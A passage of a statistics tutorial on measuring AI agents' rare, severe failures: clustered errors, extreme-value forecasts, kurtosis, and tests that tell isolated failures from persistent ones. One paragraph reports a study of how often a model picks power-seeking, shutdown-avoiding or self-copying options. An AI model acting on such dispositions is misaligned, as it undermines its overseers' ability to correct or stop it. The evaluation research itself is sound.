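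mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first term is the variance if turns were independent. The second comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of turns. The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*, which *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* defines as the variance under clustered sampling divided by the variance under simple random sampling.

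With 100 turns per run and a correlation of ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8. Ten such runs contain 1,000 turns, but they provide only about as much information about the tail fraction as 1,000 / 20.8 ≈ 48 independent turns. That number would be 1,000 if ρ were 0 and 10 if ρ were 1, because the evaluator would then learn nothing more from a run after reading one of its turns.

A correlation that looks small can therefore matter a lot when a run has many turns. In educational research, where students cluster in classes or seminar groups, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most correlations lie between 0 and 0.2, though the range is very wide. Agent runs differ from seminar groups in almost every respect, so these figures are no guide to what to expect for agents. Agent B's invented data give a correlation of about 0.19. Agent A's correlation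 is very slightly negative, because having exactly two severe turns in every run is more even than chance would produce.

Making runs longer adds little precision to a tail fraction when turns within a run are correlated. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, ten runs of 100 turns are worth about 48 independent turns, and ten runs of 1,000 turns are worth only about 50. A hundred runs of 100 turns, which also total 10,000 turns, are worth about 481. A single run can't be worth more than 1/ρ independent turns, which is five here, however long it is. An evaluator with a fixed budget who wants a precise tail fraction should therefore generally prefer more runs to longer ones, unless the failure only appears late in a run. Cutting every run short at turn 50 would give a precise but wrong estimate for agent B, because its trouble began at turn 81.

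If runs differ in length, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* suggests using the average size for m when the variation is small, or the largest size to be cautious. If the record contains no failures, the evaluator can't calculate ρ, because the data contain no variation. The evaluator can then either assume a value for ρ or use the number of runs as the sample size. Using 48 runs instead of 1,000 turns in the zero-event formula gives a rough bound of 6% of turns.

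A high intraclass correlation is also no evidence of persistence, because it treats every pair of turns in a run alike, whether they are adjacent or 90 turns apart. Agent B's correlation would still be 0.19 if its 20 severe turns were scattered throughout the bad run.

### Clustered standard errors

The design effect assumes a single correlation and is most convenient for planning. Once the data are collected, evaluators can calculate the uncertainty directly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought this method from the social sciences to the evaluation of language models.

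The *standard error* of an average is a measure of how much the average would vary if someone repeated the whole test. For n independent scores it is the standard deviation divided by √n. Miller was concerned with test questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. His formula adds a term for the pairs within each group:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) × Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)

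The sum runs over all pairs of different scores in the same group. When the scores in a pair tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. When the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error.

Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on three sets of questions. On DROP, a reading test, the clustered standard error was 1.34 and the ordinary one was 0.44. On RACE-H, also a reading test, the two differed by only 10%. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of 3.5, which for groups of ten corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. A run of 100 turns with the same correlation would have a design effect of almost 29.

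For agents, the natural group is the run. Agent B's tail fraction of 2% has an ordinary standard error of 0.44 percentage points and a clustered one of 1.9. The usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, is 1.1% to 2.9% with the ordinary standard error and −1.7% to 5.7% with the clustered one. The clustered interval is also defective, because a fraction can't be negative, but it gives a better idea of how little ten runs establish. For agent A, the clustered standard error is practically zero because all ten runs had exactly two severe turns, but an eleventh run could still have a different number.

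Both problems arise because the interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve, and ten runs aren't many. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such intervals for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. In its comparison, bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also performed poorly on small samples, while Bayesian intervals and more suitable frequentist ones were much more reliable.

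One established alternative is to classify each run as affected or clean and compute an exact binomial interval, which extends the reasoning behind the zero-event bound to other counts. The 95% interval is 0.3% to 45% of runs for B, with one affected run in ten, and 69% to 100% for A, with ten in ten. The intervals don't overlap, so ten runs of each agent are enough to show that A goes wrong in more of its runs than B. But the intervals are very wide, and ten runs are far too few to establish how often B goes wrong.

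Sometimes the run is also the wrong group. If all ten runs attempt the same task, they may share a flaw in that task, and the evaluator has learned about only one task. Miller notes that repeated answers to one question break the independence assumption just as related questions do, so he averages the repeats and treats each question as one observation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) similarly separates the variance between agents' tasks, which differ in difficulty, from the variance between repeated attempts at one task. Extra attempts reduce only the second. In Miller's example with questions of evenly spread difficulty, four attempts at each question halve the total variance, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

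Work since Miller has mostly measured how large this variation is for agents and made it easier to report. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found that an agent's pass rate from a single attempt at each task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which attempt they used. The standard deviation was still above 1.5 points when they set the model's temperature to 0, which is supposed to remove most of the randomness from its output. They conclude that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise. Measured rates of rare failures vary even more relative to their size. If each of an agent's runs has a 10% chance of going the way B's bad run did, a ten-run test will give a tail fraction of 0% about 35% of the time, 2% about 39% of the time, and 4% or more about 26% of the time.

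*Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) treats each complete repetition as one observation. In a repetition, an agent writes a software library and other agents then use it. The paper uses wider intervals suited to small samples, but cautions that with three repetitions per task the stated 95% coverage "is not guaranteed". *evalci* (2026) packages clustered standard errors and related existing methods as a software library.

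Miller's simplest suggestion is to print the number of groups beside the number of questions. For example, "2% of 1,000 turns in 10 runs, 1 of them affected" makes clear that the figure comes from a single bad run, whereas "2% of 1,000 turns" alone sounds like a precise measurement.

### Forecasting failures that a test did not contain

A count of severe events leaves out near misses. If a model gives 900 answers and all are safe, then by the zero-event bound up to 0.33% of its answers might still be harmful, or about 300 in a deployment with 90,000 queries. That bound is the same whether the model came close to a harmful answer many times or never.

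In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same queries by measuring each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows a particular behaviour. If three of 1,000 answers to the same query show the behaviour, the estimate is 0.3%. Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so in most of their experiments they instead calculate the probability of the model producing one specific harmful answer.

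The risk in a large deployment comes mainly from the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. With 900 queries, the highest value gives an idea of what the worst query in 900 looks like. A deployment of 90,000 will probably include worse ones. To estimate how much worse, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p but spreads out the tiny probabilities. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. In its upper tail, the fraction S of queries with a score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

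log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit this line to the test's ten highest scores, extend it to the point where S is 1 in 90,000, and convert the score at that point back to a probability.

The line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶, so the exponent shrinks by a quarter. Shrinking it by another quarter gives 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 1 in 32,000, for the worst query in 10,000. The next tenfold increase gives about 1 in 2,400 for the worst in 100,000.

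Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the deployment queries. *Behaviour frequency* is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%. *Aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one harmful answer appears when the model answers every query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

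Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If each of 90,000 queries had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one would be 59%.

The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and they made forecasts from small samples of the queries and checked those forecasts against the rest. The tested models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both long superseded. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

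| Average error, in powers of ten | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The tail method did better on all three quantities. It also underestimated worst-query risk less often, 34% of the time against 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give false reassurance.

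When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk, compared with 72% over all test sizes. But the average error for a nearly identical step, from 1,000 queries to 90,000, was 1.2 powers of ten. If about 86% of those forecasts were also within a factor of ten, the others must have missed by a factor of several hundred on average. The 86% also comes from a small number of cases, because 100,000 queries per substance allowed only one test of this size for each substance and model.

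In another experiment, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different sets of instructions. The forecasts of worst-query risk were much closer here, with an average error of 0.05 on a probability scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where the model had not favoured the bad option under any instructions in the test sample. They caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

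The method has other limits. A line through ten points depends heavily on which queries were sampled. The forecasts come without estimates of their uncertainty. They also assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the test contained, but people trying to misuse a model may adapt their requests to its answers.

For agents, the method's main limitation is that it forecasts whether a behaviour will appear among separate queries, not how long it will last within a run. Jones and colleagues drew each query independently. In a run, each turn's input includes everything the agent has done so far, so what agent B did at turn 81 affects what it faces at turn 82. A forecast of 20 severe answers in the next 1,000 would fit agents A and B equally well.

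In principle, an evaluator could treat a whole task as the query and "ten severe turns in a row" as the behaviour, then use the method to forecast whether such an episode will occur among many thousands of runs. But the method would need a probability for each task, which would mean running every task many times. For the version that used repeated sampling, Jones and colleagues took between 100 and 500 answers per query, which is practical for short answers but rarely for runs of several hundred turns.

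## What do skewness and kurtosis add?

Evaluators can also describe the shape of the whole distribution of losses. *Skewness* measures how lopsided the distribution is, and *kurtosis* measures how much weight its extreme values carry. People often take high kurtosis as a sign of rare, extreme events, so it can seem like a natural summary for an agent that fails rarely but severely.

To calculate either figure, an evaluator first converts each loss xᵢ to standard-deviation units, using the mean x̄ and the standard deviation s:

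zᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄) / s

Skewness is the average of the third powers, and excess kurtosis is the average of the fourth powers minus 3:

Skewness = (1/n) × Σ zᵢ³

Excess kurtosis = (1/n) × Σ zᵢ⁴ − 3

Skewness uses the cube of each deviation, which keeps the sign and gives large deviations more weight. A loss two standard deviations above the mean contributes 8 and a loss two below contributes −8, so the two cancel in a symmetric distribution, while a long tail of high losses makes skewness positive. Kurtosis uses the fourth power, which drops the sign and gives large deviations even more weight. A deviation of half a standard deviation contributes about 0.06, and a deviation of seven contributes 2,401. Excess kurtosis subtracts 3, the average for a normal distribution, so a normal distribution has an excess kurtosis of 0.

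According to Vidmar and Vratanar (2025), in *Severe problems with kurtosis*, Microsoft Excel and most statistical packages subtract 3 from kurtosis. Stata, which Cox (2010) uses in *Speaking Stata*, does not. A printed kurtosis of 3 can therefore mean a bell curve or a distribution with much heavier tails.

Agent A has a mean loss of 2 and a standard deviation of 14. Each severe turn is 98 above the mean, or seven standard deviations, and each ordinary turn is one-seventh of a standard deviation below it. The average fourth power of these standardized deviations is 0.02 × 2,401 plus a tiny remainder, or about 48.02. Subtracting 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution, gives an excess kurtosis of 45.0.

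### Kurtosis is not peakedness

For nearly a century, many people took kurtosis to measure how pointed the middle of a distribution is. Vidmar and Vratanar credit Westfall's 2014 paper, "Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905–2014. R.I.P.", with settling the matter among statisticians. Westfall showed that kurtosis responds to extreme values and reveals almost nothing about the peak. The mistake still appears online, where Vidmar and Vratanar found pictures of a narrow and a wide normal curve labelled as high and low kurtosis, although both curves have an excess kurtosis of 0.

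The arithmetic supports Westfall. If a turn is within one standard deviation of the mean, the fourth power of its standardized score is at most 1, so all such turns together can add at most 1 to the kurtosis. Agent A's 980 ordinary turns contribute 0.0004 of its kurtosis of 48.02.

Balanda and MacGillivray (1988), in *Kurtosis: A Critical Review*, prefer a deliberately vague definition of kurtosis as the movement of probability from the "shoulders" of a distribution, roughly one standard deviation from the mean, into both its centre and its tails. This definition helps to explain very low kurtosis, which occurs when most of the data are in the shoulders.

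### When every turn has one of two losses

Suppose a share p of turns is severe with loss b, and all the others have loss a. The mean is a + p(b − a), and the standard deviation is (b − a)√(p(1 − p)). A severe turn is (1 − p)(b − a) above the mean and an ordinary one is p(b − a) below it. In standard-deviation units, they are at

z = √((1 − p)/p) and z = −√(p/(1 − p))

The difference b − a has cancelled. Averaging the fourth powers gives

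p × ((1 − p)/p)² + (1 − p) × (p/(1 − p))² = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3

Subtracting another 3 gives the excess kurtosis, and the same steps with cubes give the skewness:

Skewness = (1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p))

Excess kurtosis = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6

| Share of turns that are severe | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 995.0 |
| 2% | 6.86 | 45.0 |
| 5% | 4.13 | 15.1 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0 | −2 |
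| 80% | −1.5 | 0.25 |
| 98% | −6.86 | 45.0 |

Skewness and kurtosis depend only on p here, so they repeat the tail fraction in a less readable form. Kurtosis also loses information, because it is the same for an agent that fails on 98% of turns as for one that fails on 2%. An agent that fails on about 21% of turns has an excess kurtosis of 0, the same as a normal distribution.

Skewness and kurtosis also don't give independent evidence. Kurtosis before subtracting 3 is always at least one more than the square of the skewness, and it equals that minimum when losses take only two values. A skewed distribution can still have negative excess kurtosis. For two-valued losses with 30% of turns severe, skewness is 0.87 and excess kurtosis is −1.24. *The Statistical Meaning of Kurtosis and Its New Application* is therefore wrong to claim that skewed distributions always have positive excess kurtosis.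 In *Skewness-Kurtosis*, De Michele and De Bartolo (2025) found that kurtosis tends to grow as the 4/3 power of skewness in real and simulated data, mainly in medium and large samples from heavy-tailed distributions.

The mean and standard deviation already set a lower limit on the skewness too. Meer and Weeks (2023), in *Bounded Distributions place Limits on Skewness and Larger Moments*, prove that for positive numbers, skewness is at least δ − 1/δ, where δ is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For agent A, δ is 14/2 = 7, so the skewness must be at least 7 − 1/7 ≈ 6.86, which is its actual skewness.

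Kurtosis adds information when severe turns differ in severity. Suppose an agent has 980 turns with loss 0, 19 with loss 50 and one with loss 100. Its tail fraction is 2%, the same as if all 20 severe turns had loss 50, but the one worse turn raises its excess kurtosis from 45.0 to 61.4.

There is some evidence that such differences matter for language models. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) graded the severity of models' errors and found 85 pairs of models with matching accuracy but clearly different severity distributions. Larger models were more accurate, but among the errors they made, frequency fell more slowly at the highest severities, which the error rate alone would not have revealed.

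### Kurtosis falls as failure spreads

In agent B's bad run, the first 80 turns are ordinary and the last 20 are severe. If an evaluator recalculates the figures after every turn, skewness and kurtosis are undefined through turn 80 because all losses so far are equal and the standard deviation is zero.

| After turn | Severe turns so far | Mean loss | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
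| 81 | 1 | 1.2 | 8.83 | 76.0 |
| 82 | 2 | 2.4 | 6.17 | 36.0 |
| 85 | 5 | 5.9 | 3.75 | 12.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 11.1 | 2.47 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

Kurtosis peaks at the first severe turn and then drops as the agent keeps failing. An alarm that sounds when excess kurtosis is above 10 would start at turn 81 and stop at turn 86, with 14 severe turns still to come.

Adding B's nine clean runs to the pool raises B's excess kurtosis from 0.25 back to 45.0, the same as A's. The figure is high because many harmless turns are pooled with the failure, and it would be the same for a single run of 1,000 turns that ended in 20 severe ones. High kurtosis means that extreme turns are few relative to the rest, not that they are isolated in time.

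Calculating kurtosis separately for each run can make B, the agent that collapsed, look better than A. Each of A's runs has a kurtosis of 45.0. Nine of B's runs have no value, and the tenth has 0.25. An evaluator who averages the available values and treats low kurtosis as reassuring would therefore prefer B. Treating low kurtosis as a warning of persistence doesn't work either, because B's bad run would still have a value of 0.25 if its severe turns were scattered.

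Agent C, which is mediocre for half of every run, has an excess kurtosis of −2. Each turn has a loss of either 0 or 40, and the mean and standard deviation are both 20, so every turn is exactly one standard deviation from the mean. In Balanda and MacGillivray's terms, all of its turns are in the shoulders. An excess kurtosis of −2 is the lowest possible, because the average of zᵢ⁴ is never less than the square of the average of zᵢ², which is always 1. Real losses would be noisier, but if C's losses varied around 0 and 40 in bell curves with a standard deviation of 5, its excess kurtosis would still be −1.77.

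An agent that is bad from its first turn to its last can have the same skewness and kurtosis as a good one. Adding 90 to every loss raises the mean by 90 but leaves each loss's deviation from the mean the same, so neither measure changes.

### Mixing good runs with bad ones

Pooling can also produce high kurtosis when no single run has it. Suppose the losses in each run follow a normal distribution around the same mean, but some runs are more erratic than others. (Real losses rarely go below zero, but the normal distribution keeps the algebra simple.) In a run with variance σ², the average fourth power of the deviations is 3σ⁴. Pooling runs of equal length averages σ⁴ across them, while the denominator of kurtosis squares the average of σ². The average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance, so

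Excess kurtosis = 3 × var(σ²) / (average of σ²)²

*GARCH options via local risk minimization* (2009) derives this formula for market prices whose volatility changes over time. The formula gives zero only if all runs are equally variable.

If losses have a standard deviation of 1 in nine runs and 10 in a tenth, the average variance is 10.9 and the pooled excess kurtosis is 22.3, even though the excess kurtosis within every run is 0. The tenth run is erratic throughout, so the high pooled kurtosis comes from a lasting problem rather than a few stray turns. Pooled excess kurtosis again falls as more runs are erratic, to 2.9 with five of the ten and 0 with all ten.

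Daily financial returns show both high kurtosis and clustering. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives their typical excess kurtosis as 3 to 10 and lists volatility clustering, the tendency of large movements to follow other large movements, as a standard feature of the same data. High kurtosis therefore doesn't prove that failures are isolated. *Herd behavior and aggregate fluctuations in financial markets* reports that a substantial part of the kurtosis remains after researchers adjust for changing volatility, so mixing calm and turbulent periods doesn't account for all of it. For this reason, a high value also doesn't prove that the pool contains runs of different quality.

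### One bad turn in a hundred

In a run of 100 turns where 99 have the same loss and one has a higher loss, skewness is 9.85 and excess kurtosis is 95.0. These values are the same whether the worse turn was a clumsy command with a loss of 5 or a deleted experiment with a loss of 100, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap between its loss and the others.

They are also the highest values that any 100 numbers can have. Cox reviews the proofs that a sample of n values can't exceed

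Skewness: (n − 2) / √(n − 1)

Kurtosis, before subtracting 3: (n² − 3n + 3) / (n − 1)

and that a sample reaches both limits when all its values but one are equal. (His table prints a skewness limit of 9.940 for n = 100 because his code subtracts 1/(n − 1) where the formula needs 1/√(n − 1).) The limit on excess kurtosis is very close to n − 5. One small slip in 1,000 otherwise equal turns therefore gives 995.0, and a comparison between agents with one slip each is really a comparison of how many turns they took.

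If ordinary turns vary, kurtosis rises with the size of the bad turn, but only up to a limit. Suppose 99 ordinary losses have a normal shape and the hundredth is an outlier. If the outlier is 10 of their standard deviations above their mean, excess kurtosis is about 22. At 100 standard deviations it is about 93, and at 1,000 it is about 95. Moving the outlier from 100 to 1,000 standard deviations therefore adds only 2 to excess kurtosis, whereas the largest loss and the expected shortfall over the worst 1% of turns would both rise by the full increase in the loss.

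### How far to trust an estimate

The cap on kurtosis biases estimates from small samples. Cox drew 10,000 samples of 50 values from a lognormal distribution, which has many small values and a few very large ones. Its true kurtosis is 113.9, but the kurtosis of 50 values can't exceed 48.0, and the estimates averaged 11.8. The skewness estimates averaged 2.6, against a true value of 6.2. *ERRORQUAKE* found that the lognormal was among the distributions that most often fit the severity of model errors, so evaluators of agents may encounter similar data.

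Estimates of skewness and kurtosis can be far off even in large samples. Vidmar and Vratanar drew samples of several sizes from five distributions, with 100,000 samples of each size. For the lognormal, most pairs of skewness and kurtosis estimates were still far from the true values at a sample size of 1,000. In a separate test with 1,000 samples of 100 values, the standard 95% confidence interval for the lognormal's kurtosis missed the true value every time. They conclude that reliable estimates require thousands of observations, and advise against calculating kurtosis routinely. The observations in their samples were independent, but turns in the same run usually aren't, so 1,000 turns from ten runs may be less informative than one of their samples of 1,000.

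The tail index, another shape measure, has the same problem. It describes how quickly the far end of a distribution thins out, regardless of how much of the data is there. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) scored the toxicity of a small model's text with and without noise in its inputs. With 2,000 prompts, the noise appeared to raise the tail index by 0.28, from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The 2,000-prompt run had only 100 scores beyond the threshold for the tail, and a standard test of fit had not revealed a problem.

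Another false alarm in Zhou's study came from the scale. The toxicity scores ran from 0 to 1 and piled up near 1 for the worst text. Fitting the raw scores gave four models tail indices of 0.9 to 1.2, which suggested heavy tails. Transforming the scores to remove the upper and lower limits and using a higher threshold gave indices between −0.18 and 0, which indicates light tails. Agent losses scored from 0 to 100 have the same kind of ceiling, so their apparent tail shape may partly reflect the scorer.

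Zhou found no evidence that tail shape distinguished models once their means and their averages over the worst tenth of scores matched. This is compatible with *ERRORQUAKE*, which compared the severity distribution only with the error rate. Error severity can be worth reporting even if the average of the worst cases captures most of it.

### Where the two figures help

A large skewness or kurtosis is a good reason to distrust a summary that gives only a mean and standard deviation. Agent A's mean loss is 2, but none of its turns has a loss near 2. A bell curve with the same mean and a standard deviation of 14 would produce a loss of 100 or more about once in 800 billion turns, but 1 in 50 of Agent A's turns has a loss of 100.

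Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested language models as options traders in *LiveOption*, and one result shows how a mean can mislead. In trades around companies' earnings announcements, GPT-5.6-Terra had an average return of 0.40% but a median return of −0.68%. It was the only one of eight models with a positive average, which Luo and colleagues suggest came from a few favourable cases. A few disasters can distort an average loss in the same way. Reporting the median beside the mean was enough to reveal the problem without estimating skewness.

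Kurtosis also affects how precisely an evaluator can estimate the standard deviation. If K is the kurtosis before subtracting 3, the relative standard error of the variance estimated from n independent losses is about √((K − 1)/n). With 1,000 independent losses, that is 4.5% for a bell curve and 22% for agent A's kurtosis of 48. For agent A, an error bar from the usual formula for normal data would therefore be almost five times too short.

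Perhaps the most practical use of kurtosis is to find the turns that make it high. Each turn contributes zᵢ⁴/n, so an evaluator can rank turns by their share of the kurtosis. In the earlier example with 19 losses of 50 and one of 100, the loss of 100 accounts for 47% of the kurtosis, so the evaluator would read that turn first. Sorting the losses would also put it at the top, without computing fourth powers. Either way, the evaluator has to read the surrounding turns too, because the kurtosis would be the same whether the other 19 severe turns followed immediately or were scattered across ten runs.

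## Which statistics can tell an isolated failure from a persistent one?

Agents A and B have the same pooled losses, so only a statistic that depends on the order of turns within a run can tell them apart. The simplest is a list of episode lengths. A's list has 20 entries of one turn each, while B's has a single entry of 20 turns, which is incomplete because the run ended while the agent was still failing. The evaluator should record that entry as "20+", since "20" would mean the agent returned to ordinary behaviour after 20 turns.

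A reader can take in such a list when it covers a few dozen episodes. A larger test needs a statistic that summarizes the list but still depends on its order.

### What follows a severe turn

An evaluator can look at every pair of consecutive turns. A run of 100 turns has 99 pairs, so ten such runs have 990. A pair should never join the last turn of one run to the first turn of the next. Otherwise, if a clean run followed B's bad run in the log, the evaluator would count a recovery that never happened.

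| First turn and next turn | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, then ordinary | 950 | 970 |
| Ordinary, then severe | 20 | 1 |
| Severe, then ordinary | 20 | 0 |
| Severe, then severe | 0 | 19 |

These counts give two *transition probabilities*, the chance of a severe turn after an ordinary turn and after a severe one. In A, these are 20 of 970 (2.1%) and 0 of 20. In B, they are 1 of 971 (0.1%) and 19 of 19. The second figure for B covers only 19 of its 20 severe turns because no turn follows the last one.

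The *stickiness ratio* divides the chance of a bad turn after a bad one by the chance after a good one:

Stickiness ratio = P(severe after severe) / P(severe after ordinary)

The ratio is 1 if the previous turn makes no difference, and here it is 0 for A and 971 for B. Rahman and colleagues defined it for incorrect steps instead of severe ones and found values of roughly 11 to 14 in recorded runs. A ratio of that size doesn't by itself establish persistence, because scattering B's severe turns at random within its bad run would still give about 12.

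The ratio also rises when failures rarely start, whether or not they last. Suppose an agent has a severe turn after 0.1% of its ordinary turns and after 50% of its severe ones. Its ratio is 500, but its episodes average only two turns. If those percentages were 5% and 95%, the ratio would be just 19, but the episodes would average 20 turns.

The *chance of recovery per turn* measures persistence more directly. It is the share of severe turns that are followed by an ordinary turn, excluding severe turns at the end of a run. A recovered after 20 of 20 such turns and B after 0 of 19. If the chance of recovery is r on every severe turn, an episode lasts 1/r turns on average, which is one turn for A. For B, the zero-event formula gives a 95% upper bound on r of 15%, so the average episode would last at least about seven turns. But all 19 of B's chances to recover came from one episode, so they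 are weak evidence about how long the next one would last.

### Two tests from banking

Bank supervisors face the same problem when they check a bank's value at risk. If a bank reports a daily loss limit that it expects to exceed on 1% of days, a supervisor can count the breaches. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a test that uses only this count. It compares how well two rates explain the data, the promised rate p and the observed rate p̂. For x breaches in n days, the formula that Lopez (1999), in *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models*, uses is equivalent to

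LR = 2 × [x log(p̂/p) + (n − x) log((1 − p̂)/(1 − p))]

The logarithms are natural. The result is 0 when the two rates match and grows as they diverge. If the promised rate is correct and breaches are independent, the result exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time in large samples.

Suppose a developer promised that at most 1% of turns would be severe. With 20 severe turns in 1,000, the statistic is 7.8 for both A and B, so the evaluator would reject the promise for both. If the developer had promised 2%, the statistic would be 0 for both. As Lopez points out, the test can't detect whether breaches cluster in time.

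US rules had the same weakness when Campbell surveyed these tests in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (2005). A bank had to hold more capital after more than four breaches in 250 trading days, regardless of when they occurred. Campbell argues that four breaches in a row may be a worse sign than eight spread evenly over time, but only the eight would have raised the requirement. A bank may also find it harder to recover from a string of large losses than from more of them spread out over time.

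Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, added a test of whether breaches follow one another. It classifies each day, or here each turn, as severe or not severe, and checks whether the chance of a severe turn depends on whether the previous turn was severe. The calculation has four steps.

First, the evaluator counts the four kinds of pairs in the table above. In the notation of *Data-Driven Risk Measurement by SV-GARCH-EVT Model* (2022), n₀₁ is the number of ordinary turns with a severe turn next, n₁₁ is the number of severe turns with a severe turn next, and so on. Second, the evaluator estimates the chance of a severe turn after an ordinary one, after a severe one, and overall:

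π₀ = n₀₁ / (n₀₀ + n₀₁)

π₁ = n₁₁ / (n₁₀ + n₁₁)

π = (n₀₁ + n₁₁) / (n₀₀ + n₀₁ + n₁₀ + n₁₁)

Third, the evaluator calculates how probable the observed sequence is with one rate for all turns, and how probable it is with two rates that depend on the previous turn. On a logarithmic scale, these are

One rate: (n₀₀ + n₁₀) log(1 − π) + (n₀₁ + n₁₁) log π

Two rates: n₀₀ log(1 − π₀) + n₀₁ log π₀ + n₁₀ log(1 − π₁) + n₁₁ log π₁

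A count of zero contributes nothing. Fourth, the evaluator doubles the difference and compares it with 3.84.

With one rate, the log-likelihood is −97.84 for both agents, because each has 20 severe turns among the second turns of its pairs. With two rates, it rises only to −97.42 for A but to −7.88 for B. The test statistics, twice these increases, are 0.8 for A and 180 for B, so A's severe turns are consistent with independent failures but B's are not.

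The test also rejects independence when severe turns follow one another less often than they would by chance, so the evaluator should check that π₁ is larger than π₀ before calling the failures persistent. It can reject independence even when episodes are short. For example, the statistic is 5.7 for a single run of 100 turns in which the only two severe turns are adjacent.

An evaluator can add the two statistics to test the count and the independence together. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) applied all three tests to forecasts for a fund that tracks the US stock market. Its main results include only the count test, which does not detect clustering. The other two are in an appendix, where the independence test rejected all four versions of the paper's own model and two standard alternatives on new data. The paper attributes the clustering to calm and turbulent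 periods in the market.

### Failures with gaps in them

Christoffersen's test compares each turn only with the one before it, so it can miss a persistent problem in which severe and ordinary turns alternate. Suppose an invented agent D has nine clean runs, and in its tenth, turns 61 to 100 alternate between severe and ordinary, starting with severe. The problem lasts 40 turns, but D's four pair counts are the same as A's, and so are its stickiness ratio, its chance of recovery per turn and its test result.

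Looking further back solves this. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (2017) describes a test by Engle and Manganelli that uses regression to predict each breach from several earlier ones. For agent D, the turn two places back would be an excellent predictor. Campbell also describes a test based on the time between breaches. If breaches are independent, the time since the last one should not affect how much longer the next one takes to occur.

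Another approach is to count clusters in a way that tolerates short gaps. Extreme value theory has a measure for this, the *extremal index*. It ranges from 0 to 1, with lower values for stronger clustering, and *A new blocks estimator for the extremal index* (2021) describes one interpretation of it as the reciprocal of the average cluster size. For recorded turns, a simple estimate is

Extremal index ≈ number of clusters / number of severe turns

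This gives 20/20 = 1 for A and 1/20 = 0.05 for B. B's figure could have been lower if its run had continued.

The evaluator has to decide what counts as a cluster. In the *runs estimator*, which *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) reviews, two severe turns belong to different clusters if at least a chosen number of consecutive ordinary turns separate them. ("Runs" here means sequences, not an agent's attempts at a task.) If one ordinary turn is enough, each cluster is a failure episode, and D's index is 1. If the evaluator requires two, D's severe turns form one cluster and its index falls to 0.05, the same as B's. Requiring two would also keep B's episode as one cluster if a single turn in the middle fell just below the severity threshold.

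The *blocks estimator* divides the record into blocks of equal length and counts each block with a severe turn as one cluster. If each block is a whole run, A's index is 10/20 = 0.5, even though its severe turns are all separate. A long block can combine unrelated failures in this way, and a short one can split a persistent failure.

Ferro and Segers (2003) avoided this choice by working from the gaps between extreme values. *Threshold selection for extremal index estimation* (2020) restates their result. In the limit of very high thresholds, the gaps fall into two groups, with near-zero gaps inside clusters and long, exponentially distributed gaps between them. The share of long gaps is the extremal index. If Tᵢ is the number of turns from one severe turn to the next and there are N such gaps, the estimate, which *Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems* (2016) prints as computer code,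 is

θ = 2 × (Σ(Tᵢ − 1))² / (N × Σ(Tᵢ − 1)(Tᵢ − 2))

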